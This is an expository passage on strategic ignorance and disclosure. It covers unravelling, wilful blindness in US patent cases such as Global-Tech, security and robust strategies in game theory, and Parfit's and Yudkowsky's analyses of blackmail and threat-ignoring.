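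A law could close this loophole by requiring the tests themselves, but sellers would then have to pay for tests whose results may not be useful. *Test Design* studies sellers who choose both what to find out and what to disclose, such as a PhD student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for an academic job. She can tell employers if the journal invites her to revise the paper and say nothing if it rejects it, and employers may not know whether she submitted it. *Test Design* concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market in which sellers choose the information. It also finds that a planner could make the market more efficient and reduce wasteful spending on tests by raising the standard for a pass.

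Punishing those who hide bad news also changes what silence means. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) studied firms that investors can sue for failing to disclose unfavourable information, and found that the risk of being sued discourages firms from disclosing good news.

For example, suppose the seller of the product worth 0 or 10 must pay 6 to prove good news, perhaps because doing so reveals his recipe to competitors. If buyers value a silent seller's product at 3.33, he gains 6.67 by disclosing, which is more than the cost, so he discloses. A law then forces every seller with bad news to reveal it. Buyers now value a silent seller's product at 5 or more, because silent sellers are either ignorant or hiding good news. Disclosing good news now gains the seller at most 5, which is less than it costs, so he stays silent. Once sellers with good news are silent too, buyers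 value a silent seller's product at 6.67.

Marinovic and Varas do not count this as an argument against liability. They find that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to inform investors, especially when disclosing the information would help competitors. The sellers in the example save the cost of proving their good news, and buyers still learn from their silence that the news is not bad.

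### Whether people distrust silence enough

Unravelling also depends on how listeners interpret silence. In a simple experimental game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. They disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling stopped before only those with the worst information stayed silent.

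Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would respond, and the more a sender expected to gain from silence, the more he withheld. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The senders therefore withheld information because they correctly expected some receivers to judge silence too favorably, not simply because they had failed to work out the theory.

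A few trusting buyers may not stop the process, but many do. In the market with five machines, suppose 60 per cent of buyers always pay 3 when a seller is silent, and the rest pay what the silent sellers' machines are worth on average. Sellers do not know which kind of buyer they will meet. If only the sellers of the machines worth 1 and 2 are silent, each expects to receive 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4. The seller of the machine worth 2 therefore stays silent, while the seller of the machine worth 3 still discloses. The trusting buyers pay 3 for machines worth 1.5 on average.

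The importance of feedback suggests that people learn to distrust silence more easily when they often make the same kind of decision and soon discover what the other side was hiding. A regular supplier may find it hard to keep hiding bad news from a restaurant by staying silent. Someone who buys a house every twenty years gets much less practice at noticing what a seller leaves out.

Even rational suspicion can also leave everyone worse off. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, study a proposer who privately sees several possible policies and reveals only the one he proposes. A responder can approve it or keep the status quo. She has to ask why he chose this policy and what he left out.

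In their example, each policy gives the proposer a payoff of *x* and the responder 2 − *x*, while the status quo gives both 0. A policy chosen at random would give each of them 1 on average. If the proposer has three policies and always picks his favourite, its average *x* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, which leaves the responder 0.17. With a fourth policy, the average rises to 2.08 and the responder expects to lose 0.08 by approving, so if she can't judge proposals for herself, she rejects them all.

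The outcome is less extreme if she might be able to judge the proposal. Suppose the proposer has eight policies and there is a one in four chance that she can see what a proposal would bring her. He then offers a mutually beneficial policy about 84 per cent of the time. But she accepts only about 17 per cent of the proposals she cannot evaluate, so only 34 per cent pass overall. He averages 0.58 and she averages 0.1. If he could let the policy be chosen at random instead, he would average 0.90 and she would average 1.03.

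The person who must approve the proposals cannot improve the outcome just by becoming more trusting. If she approved every policy she could not judge, the proposer would offer harmful ones often enough to make approving them a mistake. Ali and colleagues find that both may gain if she becomes more likely to understand the proposals, mainly because more of his good ones then pass. Like the ignorant sellers in Dye's model, a proposer with a good policy is worse off because he cannot prove that he is not hiding something.

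### Wilful blindness

Some laws, like the headmaster's rule, punish only people who knew a particular fact. This gives people a reason not to learn it, as judges noticed long before economists modelled it. In 1882, an American trial judge told a jury that no one may close his eyes to all sources of information and then plead that he saw nothing. In 1899, the US Supreme Court said that a bank officer broke the law against wilfully certifying cheques that customers could not cover if he purposely avoided finding out whether the customer had the money.

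The modern American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. In 1997, the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer carried no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market.

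Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. He was in the same position as the agent whom the Baron hires and tells nothing. His letter was honest, but its value to Pentalpha depended on his not knowing about the copying.

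SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998, and Sunbeam told Pentalpha about the lawsuit in April. Pentalpha kept selling the fryers to other American retailers, so SEB sued it too, in part for inducing Sunbeam and the others to infringe the patent. Pentalpha replied that it had not known about the patent before April 1998.

The Court agreed that a company is liable for inducing infringement only if it knows that the acts it encourages infringe a patent. But it ruled that wilful blindness also counts as knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the Court had never before applied this criminal-law doctrine to a civil patent case.

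The Court found enough evidence of both. Pentalpha had researched the market and thought SEB's fryer worth copying almost completely. Its president was an inventor with many US patents and knew that products for foreign markets usually lacked US patent markings. The judges could think of no reason for Pentalpha to hide the copying from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge, because someone may think it likely that a device infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. He also doubted that people who avoid the truth are always as guilty as people who know it. He compared a lawyer who knowingly arranges for a client to lie in court with one who avoids learning whether the client is lying.

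Kennedy thought juries could still find knowledge without the doctrine. They often have to infer it from conduct, and efforts to avoid confirming a suspicion may be good evidence that the defendant already knew. He also pointed out that knowledge need not mean certainty. On his view, Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer could help prove that it knew about the patent, but the Court should not punish a company that did not know.

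The two approaches can lead to different mistakes. If silence is only evidence of knowledge, a company that deliberately avoided learning a fact can escape liability by convincing the jury that it never learned it. The company is still liable if avoidance can replace knowledge, but a jury may then mistake an ordinary oversight, such as forgetting to tell a lawyer where a design came from, for deliberate avoidance.

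### Patents that engineers do not read

The requirement of a high probability can protect people who avoid information before they suspect anything specific. Pentalpha was dealing with a particular product and had good reason to suspect that it was patented. A company that tells its engineers never to read patents may have no such suspicion about any one patent, so it is much harder to show that it was wilfully blind to the one it later infringed.

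American patent law gives companies a reason to avoid learning about patents. Someone who makes or sells a patented invention without permission owes ordinary damages whether or not they knew of the patent. But under section 284 of the Patent Act, a court can increase the damages to up to three times the original amount, and courts generally reserve this for wilful or similarly serious misconduct. Knowing about a patent can therefore increase the damages a company owes, so some lawyers have advised engineers not to read patents at all.

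Suppose 10 per cent of a company's products infringe a patent if its engineers read none, and each infringement costs 100 in ordinary damages. The company expects to pay 10 per product. If the engineers read patents, they can redesign half of the infringing products, but they wrongly decide that the patents do not cover the other half. If a court always triples the damages for those remaining products, the company expects to pay 0.05 × 300 = 15 per product. The company pays less if its engineers leave the patents unread, even though reading them would halve the infringements.

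The result depends on how often courts treat such mistakes as wilful. If they triple the damages with probability *w*, a company that reads patents expects to pay 5 + 10*w* per product. Reading is cheaper when *w* is below one half.

Some evidence suggests that companies reason this way. Some participants in hearings described in a 2003 US Federal Trade Commission report said they did not read their competitors' patents because they feared triple damages. These statements show that the motive exists, but not how many engineers would otherwise have read patents or how many infringements doing so would have prevented. Engineers may also ignore patents because they are long and hard to understand.

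The current rule on increased damages for patent infringement dates from *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016). The Supreme Court dropped the requirement to prove that the risk of infringement was objectively high, and said that courts should generally judge an infringer by what he knew when he acted. Previously, a company could escape increased damages with a reasonable defence that its lawyers thought of only after the lawsuit began. The change makes deliberate infringement harder to excuse, but it also ties the penalty more closely to knowledge, so companies still have a reason not to read patents.

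In section 298 of the Patent Act, Congress barred patent owners from using a company's failure to get legal advice, or to show that advice to the jury, as proof that the company infringed wilfully. Without this rule, jurors might assume, like the buyers of unlabelled machines, that a company with a favourable opinion would have produced it. But a company may keep its lawyer's letter private to protect other confidential advice, or may never have asked for one because it did not know the patent existed.

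### What each standard does to the honestly ignorant

The standards differ in how much knowledge they require. In *Global-Tech*, the Court defined a reckless person as one who knows of a substantial and unjustified risk of wrongdoing. A negligent person should have known of such a risk but did not. The table applies each standard to four companies that did not actually know they were infringing a patent.

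| Standard | Strongly suspected a patent and avoided checking | Knew of a serious risk and went ahead | Carelessly noticed no risk | Could not reasonably have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Wilful blindness | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Recklessness | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| "Should have known" | Liable | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
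| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |

The appeals court in *Global-Tech* had held Pentalpha liable for disregarding a known risk that SEB had a patent. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this test because it required only a known risk, rather than a high probability, and no active effort to stay ignorant. The Court accepted that some careless companies would escape liability, because it wanted to limit liability for inducing infringement to cases close to actual knowledge.

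A "should have known" standard covers those companies regardless of what they knew. It treats each one as if it had learned whatever a careful company would have learned, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. A company therefore gains nothing by skipping an inquiry that a careful one would have made. It is difficult, though, to decide how much inquiry to expect.

Suppose a patent search costs 10 and would prevent 300 of harm to a patent owner if it found a relevant patent. With a 5 per cent chance of finding one, the search prevents 15 of harm on average, so a careful company would make it. With a 2 per cent chance, it prevents only 6, so a careful company would not. A court that overestimates the chance in the second case will punish a company for reasonable ignorance, and a court that underestimates it in the first will excuse a company that should have searched.

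Strict liability avoids this judgement. The company with a 2 per cent chance of infringing still skips the search, because it expects to pay only 6 in damages and the search would cost 10. If it has infringed, it pays the owner 300, even though a careful company would also have skipped the search.

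## Strategies that work whatever the opponent knows

Strict liability doesn't reward a company for staying ignorant, but it makes a company more careful only if the company has heard of it. A strategy's security level is the lowest average payoff it can bring, whatever the opponent knows or does. A player's security strategy is the one with the highest security level. The Baron's blackmail earns him 10 if the Countess has heard of it, but its security level is −100 because she may not have. If he never threatens anyone and always stays silent, his security level is 0.

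### Being found out

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked how much a player loses if his opponent learns his plan. They compared two versions of a zero-sum game, according to Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018) in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*. In the "minorant" game, the first player chooses his strategy, and the second learns it before choosing hers. In the "majorant" game, the order is reversed. If a strategy involves tossing a coin, the other player learns the odds but not how the coin lands.

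Von Neumann's minimax theorem, from 1928, shows that in a two-player zero-sum game, learning the other player's strategy gives no advantage if that player has chosen well. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) calls the average payoff when both players choose well the value of the game. One player can guarantee that she gains at least this much on average, and the other can guarantee that he loses no more than this on average, even if each knows the other's strategy.

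In matching pennies with a stake of 1, suppose the player who wants the coins to match shows heads with probability *h*. An opponent who knows *h* shows whichever side the player is less likely to show, so the player's average payoff is −|2*h* − 1|.

| Player's plan | Opponent knows the plan | Opponent also sees the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads | −1 | −1 |
| Heads 60% of the time | −0.2 | −1 |
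| Heads 50% of the time | 0 | −1 |

Only the even toss guarantees an average of 0 against an opponent who knows the plan, but it also averages exactly 0 against a careless one. If the opponent shows heads 70 per cent of the time, a player who always shows heads averages 0.4, and a player who tosses evenly gives up that profit.

The reason to toss the coin is less obvious when a player expects an evenly matched opponent, since every plan then averages 0. Reny and Robson (2004) give one in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*. In their model, each player assigns some probability to his opponent having "found out" his strategy, and this probability differs between players. In matching pennies, a player who sees even a small chance of this strictly prefers the even toss, because all plans do equally well if his opponent has not found out his strategy, but every plan except the even toss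 loses on average if she has.

In Chicken, a driver who plans to dare benefits from being found out, because the other driver then swerves. Drivers with different beliefs about how likely they are to be found out will therefore choose different plans. Reny and Robson interpret the randomness in an equilibrium as partly deliberate randomising and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which plan a player has chosen.

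### When the coin toss leaks

The last column of the matching-pennies table shows the limit of this protection. A player who tosses a coin relies on his good and bad results averaging out, but an opponent who sees the coin can make every result a bad one. If *σ*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* and *u*(*a*, *b*) is the player's payoff when the opponent does *b*, an opponent who knows only the odds can hold him to

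min over *b* of Σ *σ*(*a*) *u*(*a*, *b*),

while one who sees each action can hold him to

Σ *σ*(*a*) × (min over *b* of *u*(*a*, *b*)).

Alon, Emek and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Leakage in Games* that security strategies get their power from randomising, so truly robust methods should take into account leaks about the action the player has drawn. In their model, the opponent learns the answers to a fixed number of yes-or-no questions about that action.

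The damage from leaked information depends on how many actions the player has. In matching pennies there are only two, so one yes-or-no answer reveals the player's choice. Suppose instead that someone hides a coin at random in one of eight boxes and a seeker may open only one. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question doubles her chance of finding it, from one in eight with no questions to certainty after three. Choosing each box with equal probability is still the hider's best plan.

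An opponent may also see the action unreliably. In matching pennies, if she sees the coin correctly with probability *p*, where *p* is at least 1/2, a player who tosses evenly averages 1 − 2*p*. If she is right three times in four, he loses half his stake on average. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, studied games in which the follower knows the leader's odds and also sees a noisy version of his action. They proved that the result lies between what the players would get if she could not see the action and what they would get if she saw it perfectly.

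The table gives one of their examples, with the amount the leader pays the follower. A negative amount means the follower pays the leader.

| | Leader takes action 1 | Leader takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower takes action 1** | 8 | −6 |
| **Follower takes action 2** | −2 | 2 |

If the follower cannot see the leader's action, the leader should take action 1 four times in nine, and he then loses about 0.22 on average. If she sees it perfectly, he should take action 2 every time, and he loses 2. Athanasakos and Perlaza find that his loss falls from 2 towards 0.22 as her observation becomes noisier.

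A leader who does not know how well the follower can see has to choose which risk to take. If he uses the four-in-nine mixture and she sees everything, he loses 4.67 on average. If he always takes action 2, he never loses more than 2, but if she sees nothing, he loses 1.78 more than he would with the mixture.

The same problem arises in Kuhle's game, in which commanders scout each other's plans. If each side's scouts are right two times in three and either commander can refuse battle, each wins half the time. But if one commander can force a battle whenever his scouts report a favourable position, he wins two thirds of the time. If he can also withdraw whenever the enemy is willing to fight, and attack only when the enemy wants to avoid battle, he wins four times in five. The enemy chooses between plans at random in all three cases, but this offers little protection when scouts can partly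 see the chosen plan and the enemy cannot refuse to fight.

### Dominant strategies

In another of Athanasakos and Perlaza's examples, the follower gains nothing by seeing the leader's action. Depending on what the follower does, the leader receives 5 or 6 if he takes his first action and loses 1 or 3 if he takes his second. He therefore always takes the first, however well she can see his choice.

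The leader's first action is a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any other strategy against everything the opponent might do. A dominant strategy is also a security strategy, because no other strategy has a higher worst-case payoff. A player who has a dominant strategy doesn't need to guess what the opponent knows or intends.

A familiar example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to a bidder. If he bids £110 and the next-highest bid is £105, he wins and loses £5. If he bids £90 and the highest other bid is £95, he misses a gain of £5. Bidding £100 avoids both mistakes whatever the others bid, so he has no reason to investigate them.

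This strategy guarantees that the bidder will not lose money, but it does not guarantee him a profit. If the seller learns that he has bid £100 and the next highest bid is £60, an accomplice can bid £99. No other bid would have earned the bidder more against these bids, but he gains £1 instead of £40. He therefore benefits from keeping his bid secret, even though he never has a reason to change it.

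The definition also compares the player's actions while holding the opponent's action fixed. In the bakers' game, a normal batch is the leader's dominant strategy, but he does better with a large batch if the follower sees it, because seeing it changes what she does. Similarly, the Countess is 10 better off refusing than paying, whether the Baron stays silent or reveals the affair, but she pays because he has made his choice depend on hers.

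### When others follow their strategies

Many games have no dominant strategies, so game theorists also study weaker conditions. One is ex post equilibrium, in which each player's strategy remains a best response even after he learns all the others' private information, as long as they play their equilibrium strategies.

Suppose two dealers bid for a cabinet in the same kind of auction. Each has examined a different half of it and made an estimate. To either dealer, the cabinet is worth his own estimate plus half of the other's. If each bids one and a half times his own estimate, their strategies form an ex post equilibrium.

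For example, if the estimates are £40 and £60, the dealers bid £60 and £90. The second dealer wins and pays £60 for a cabinet worth £80 to him. The first would have had to pay £90 for a cabinet worth only £70 to him. Neither would change his bid if he learned the other's estimate, so neither gains by spying.

But each dealer relies on the other to bid as expected. If the second dealer's estimate is only £10 and he bids £58 by mistake instead of £15, the first wins with his bid of £60 and pays £58 for a cabinet worth £45. In the painting auction, another bidder's mistake could not have caused such a loss, because the painting was worth £100 to the bidder whatever anyone else thought of it.

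### Equilibria that survive a leak

Robson (1994), in *An Informationally Robust Equilibrium for Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Games*, considered a different weakness, that some equilibria depend on the players being certain that neither will see the other's move. According to *Informationally Robust Equlibria* (2003), an equilibrium is informationally robust if it is the limit of equilibria of slightly altered games, in which one player's action might become known before the other acts, as the chance of this happening approaches zero.

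Suppose a host decides what to cook while a guest decides which wine to bring. The host's payoff comes first.

| | Guest brings white | Guest brings red |
|---|---|---|
| **Host cooks fish** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Host cooks meat** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Meat with red wine is an equilibrium, because if the guest brings red, the host gets 1 whatever he cooks. Suppose the guest has a small probability *ε* of hearing about the menu in time. If she would otherwise bring red, fish gives the host (1 − *ε*) × 1 + *ε* × 2 = 1 + *ε*, while meat still gives him 1. He therefore cooks fish however small *ε* is, and a guest who understands this brings white, so only fish with white wine is informationally robust.

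A small leak matters here because the host was indifferent between fish and meat. Such a leak cannot upset an equilibrium in which each player would lose a definite amount by changing his action. In Chicken, a driver who swerves while the other dares gets −1. If he dares instead, he gets 1 if the other sees this in time and −10 otherwise, so he changes his plan only if he thinks the chance of being seen in time is above 9/11, or about 82 per cent. Both equilibria in which one driver gives way are therefore informationally robust, so Robson's condition does not determine which driver should swerve.

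Equilibria are harder to protect against doubts about what the other player knows. Kajii and Morris (1997) call an equilibrium robust to incomplete information if behaviour close to it remains possible in every game where the payoffs are almost certainly the original ones but the players may be unsure of this. They show that many games have no robust equilibrium, even among games with equilibria in which each player would lose by changing his action.

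An example adapted from the economist Ariel Rubinstein shows how a small doubt can spread. Two partners each gain 1 if both invest, but one who invests alone loses 2, so each should invest only if she is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. The first partner has a one in a thousand chance of being unable to invest. If she can invest, her computer automatically emails the second partner's computer, which sends a confirmation. The computers keep confirming each other's messages until a message gets lost, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening each time.

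If the second partner receives no message, it is slightly more likely that the first cannot invest than that her message was lost. He thinks the chance that she will invest is less than half, so he does not invest. If the first partner sends a message but gets no reply, her message is slightly more likely to have been lost than his reply. She thinks he probably received nothing and will not invest, so she does not invest either. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so they never invest, even though both could have gained in 999 cases out of 1,000.

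Bergemann and Morris (2017) ask what an observer can predict about a game when the players may have additional information. In some games he can predict very little. In Chicken, for example, a driver can reasonably swerve or go straight, depending on what he expects the other driver to do, so the observer cannot rule out any outcome, including a crash.

### Strategies that do not depend on what the other has seen

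When people deal with each other repeatedly, each may also have to guess what the other has observed. Two firms might agree to keep prices high, but each can secretly offer discounts. If one firm hears a rumour that the other is discounting, its best response may depend on whether the other has heard a similar rumour about the first firm, and so on.

*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) studies equilibria that avoid this guessing. An equilibrium is belief-free if, at every point in the game, each player's strategy for the remaining rounds is a best response whatever he believes the other has observed. Such an equilibrium always exists, because the players can repeat an equilibrium of the one-round game and ignore everything they observe. The two firms would do this by offering discounts every month.

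Two firms can do much better by making each other indifferent. Suppose each firm earns 2 a month if neither offers a discount. A secret discount earns a firm 1 more and costs the other 3, so each earns 0 if both offer one. Each firm hears a rumour about the other's price that is right nine times in ten, and each values money next month at 90 per cent of money now.

Each firm keeps its price high if it hears that the other kept its price high, and offers a discount with a probability of 46.3 per cent if it hears that the other offered one.

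A discount raises the chance of a bad rumour from 10 to 90 per cent. This raises the chance that the other firm will discount next month by 0.8 × 0.463, or about 37 percentage points. The expected cost is 0.37 × 3 × 0.9 = 1, which equals the gain from the discount. A firm facing this rule therefore does equally well whether or not it discounts, so it does not need to know which rumours the other has heard and may as well follow the same rule. In the long run, both firms keep their prices high about 93 per cent of the time and earn about 1.85 a month.

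Ely and colleagues also show that strategies from different belief-free equilibria can sometimes be combined. If the same actions are best responses in each period of two such equilibria, the first player's strategy from one and the second player's strategy from the other also form an equilibrium. The players can therefore follow different equilibria and still both be playing best responses.

But belief-free strategies cannot support every outcome that patient players could sustain in other ways. In many repeated games, players who value the future enough can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than he could secure alone. Ely and colleagues find that belief-free equilibria support this range of outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game the two firms play, but not in most other games, even when players observe each other almost perfectly.

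Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* raises the more practical objection that these equilibria are not robust to small changes in how potential opponents behave. If the other firm responds to a bad rumour with a discount only 45 per cent of the time, a discount gains 1 and costs about 0.97, so it pays to offer one every month. The equilibrium still works if a firm is wrong about which rumours the other has heard, but it can fail if the firm is slightly wrong about how the other responds to them.

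### The price of a guarantee

In Chicken, the security strategy is to swerve, which guarantees at least −1. A driver who dares with probability *p* averages −1 − 9*p* if the other always dares, so any chance of daring lowers the guarantee. If both drivers follow their security strategies, each gets 0. But a driver who knows that the other will swerve can dare and get 1, leaving the other with the guaranteed −1. A driver averages −0.1 in the equilibrium where both randomise, and gets 1 if he openly removes his steering wheel.

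Leonardos and Melolidakis explain that a security strategy may be a poor choice outside zero-sum games because it prepares for an opponent who wants to do as much harm as possible. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who pursues her own interests does that, but in Chicken the other driver does not want to crash. They also prove that, leaving aside games with certain ties, a player who would otherwise randomise in an equilibrium where both players use all their actions can gain by openly committing himself, unless his equilibrium strategy is already a security strategy. A player who protects himself against an opponent who discovers his strategy may therefore miss a chance to benefit from her knowing it.

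A security strategy can guarantee far less than a commitment earns when the opponent knows about it. In the usual version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two people each claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, both receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower claim, plus $2 for the person who made it and minus $2 for the other. The security strategy is to claim $2, which guarantees at least $2. If one player openly commits to claiming $100, the other does best to claim $99, which gives her $101 and him $97. But if she does not know about his commitment and claims $2, he gets nothing.

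In the blackmail game, the Countess's security strategy is to refuse, because if the Baron reveals the affair anyway, she loses 100 by refusing and 110 by paying. But a guarantee of losing no more than 100 is hardly worth having, so she needs to compare her average losses from refusing and from paying against the Barons she is likely to meet.

Suppose each Countess meets one Baron. A share *q* of the Barons know nothing of her policy and threaten regardless of what they expect. The rest threaten only if they expect to profit. If she refuses every threat and the profit-seeking Barons know or predict this, only the share *q* make threats, and she loses 100*q* on average.

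Suppose she pays ignorant Barons. If staying ignorant costs a Baron less than the 10 he can gain by it, profit-seeking Barons will stay ignorant and make demands too. She then pays every Baron she meets and loses 10. Refusing everyone would lose her 100*q*, so it is better only if *q* is below 0.10. If staying ignorant costs a Baron more than 10, only the share *q* remain ignorant. She then loses 10*q*, which is less than she would lose by paying every Baron or by refusing them all.

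| Share who threaten whatever they expect | She refuses everyone | She pays the ignorant, and ignorance is cheap | She pays the ignorant, and ignorance costs more than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | 3 |

Ignorance may be cheap for some Barons and expensive for others. If a share *z* of those who look for profit can stay ignorant cheaply, paying the ignorant costs her 10*q* + 10(1 − *q*)*z*. Refusing everyone is then better only if *q* is below

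*z* / (9 + *z*).

The cutoff falls from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent if half of them can do so, and to about 1.1 per cent if one in ten can.

The cutoff also depends on the size of the demand. When ignorance is easy for everyone and each Baron demands *D*, refusing is better if *q* is below *D*/100. If blackmailers learn that ignorant Barons can get 60 instead of 10, she does better by refusing everyone unless at least 60 per cent of them would threaten her anyway.

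### Where unconditional commitments belong

The Countess commits unconditionally to refusing everyone, so no Baron gains by staying ignorant of her policy. But the policy deters only Barons who know of it or predict it.

Suppose 2 per cent of Barons threaten her regardless of whether they expect payment, and a share *m* of the others threaten her because they wrongly expect it. If she refuses everyone, she loses 100 × (0.02 + 0.98*m*) on average. This is more than the 10 she would lose by paying every Baron if *m* is above about 8.2 per cent. A small number of misinformed Barons can therefore cancel the advantage of refusing everyone, even though no Baron can manipulate that policy.

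The Countess's policy of refusing can protect her even from a Baron who does not know about it. If he knows that more than one Countess in eleven refuses, and he cannot tell whether this one would, he is not sure enough of payment to threaten her. Barons who have not heard of her are a danger only if they also think refusals are rare.

An opponent often learns of a commitment by watching what a player does. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies followers who have seen only a limited number of the leader's past actions and must estimate the odds of each action from them. In one of its zero-sum examples, this uncertainty helps the leader, and the benefit shrinks as the follower sees more. In a zero-sum game, the follower's best response is the worst one for the leader, so any mistake she makes can only help him. In another example, where the players' interests are not completely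 opposed, the uncertainty always hurts the leader.

In Conitzer's security game, the defender gets 6.5 by playing rows *a* and *b* equally often, because the attacker is then willing to choose column A. But about half the time, an attacker who has watched for 25 days will have seen *a* more often than *b*. If he relies on what he has seen, he will then choose column B, which leaves the defender with 1. The defender's average therefore falls to 3.75.

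The defender can reduce the risk by playing *b* 60 per cent of the time. If the attacker knew these odds exactly, the defender would get 6.4, slightly less than before. But an attacker who watches for 25 days now chooses B only about 15 per cent of the time, and the defender averages 5.54.

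## Blackmail and exceptions for opponents who did not know

An attacker who misreads the defender's odds reduces the defender's average payoff. When someone has resolved to refuse all threats, an opponent who misjudges that resolve can ruin them both. Philosophers and decision theorists have argued since the 1980s about whether such a person should make an exception for an opponent who did not know of the resolve.

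### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a society of people who are transparent, meaning that they cannot deceive each other. They are also never self-denying, meaning that they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Then one of them turns himself into a threat-fulfiller. He will now carry out any threat he has made, even if doing so is worse for him, but he still makes a threat only if he expects to gain by it.

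Everyone can see that a threat-fulfiller carries out his threats, so everyone believes him. He can claim the largest share of any joint profit by threatening not to cooperate. He can even make slaves of the others by threatening to destroy them and himself. The others can defend themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, who ignore threats whatever the consequences. A threat-fulfiller can see that a threat-ignorer would not give in and that he would then have to carry out his threat, so he does not make it.

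In an appendix, Parfit worked out how much a person gains from each change.

| | Gains most if | Gains nothing if | Can end up better off than before anyone changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat-fulfiller** | Nobody else ignores threats | Everyone else ignores threats | Yes |
| **Threat-ignorer** | Everyone else fulfils threats | Nobody else fulfils threats | No |

The most a threat-ignorer can gain is to keep what a threat-fulfiller would have taken from him. Parfit thought that each person would probably still do best to become both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, whatever the others did. But he thought everyone might be worse off if they all did this, because someone might foolishly threaten a person who would not give in.

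The argument depends on transparency. In reality, a person who loses little by refusing to give in to a small threat proves very little, because anyone who wanted to look like a threat-ignorer would do the same. Parfit concluded that threat-fulfillers should welcome infallible lie detectors.

### A threat from someone who forgot

In Parfit's main example, two people live on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and uses a bomb to make the other his slave. The slave can't solve the problem by killing his master, because the bomb explodes unless the master regularly dials a secret number. Instead, the slave frees himself by openly becoming a threat-ignorer, which works because the master neglected to threaten in advance that he would ignore such a change.

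One day the master briefly forgets that the slave has changed. He demands a coconut and threatens to blow them both up. The slave refuses, and they both die.

The slave's disposition to ignore threats protects him only while the master remembers it. Parfit held that it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational for him to ignore this particular threat, because ignoring it was disastrous for him and better for nobody.

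The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He held that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the person's interest. According to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Gauthier at first accepted that the slave should refuse and die, but later said that people don't have to keep to a disposition once they know it has failed to make their lives go better.

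Parfit answered by supposing that ignoring threats had already saved the slave's life and that a rescue party had just landed on the beach. In that case, the disposition to ignore threats has done the slave more good than harm overall, so Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should die over a coconut, even though he could go free that day.

Gauthier's revision could also remove the protection that made the disposition worth having. Suppose the slave will give in whenever a threat shows that his disposition has failed. Every deadly threat shows this, and the slave is transparent, so the master can demand coconuts even if he has forgotten nothing. To stay safe, the slave must refuse unless the master really forgot. His rule is then the same as that of the Countess, who refuses only those who knew that she would.

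The slave's exception does no harm if forgetting is pure bad luck, as it is in the example. But elsewhere in the book, Parfit imagines hypnotists who change a person's beliefs and make him forget that they did so. A master who could hire such a hypnotist would have a reason to have him erase the memory of the slave's change of character every morning.

### Whose strategy is fixed

A decision theorist would ask why the master could exploit the slave when each could ruin the other. *The Blackmail Equation* gives an answer for the Baron and the Countess, based on a model by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and artificial intelligence.

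For each of his four strategies, the Baron works out how the Countess would respond if she knew he had adopted it. She would pay only a blackmailer, so he chooses blackmail. If he is certain that she would pay, it does not matter how much he would suffer by carrying out the threat. He could just as well threaten to burn his palace and boil himself in tar, because he expects never to do it.

The Baron's reasoning is correct only if the Countess treats his strategy as a fact she cannot influence. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". If the Countess held it instead, she would consider how the Baron would adapt to each of her strategies. He would threaten her if her strategy were to pay and leave her alone if it were to refuse, so she would choose to refuse and keep her 10.

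The Baron and the Countess cannot both be in this position, because whoever holds it needs the other to take their strategy as given and adapt to it. If both held it, each would be choosing a strategy to influence the other while treating the other's strategy as beyond influence. But both can believe they hold it. In that case, he commits to revealing the affair, she commits to refusing, and each loses 100.

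The post says its argument is a simplification. For example, the Countess may speculate about what else the Baron might do, as long as both know that her speculations will never affect her decision.

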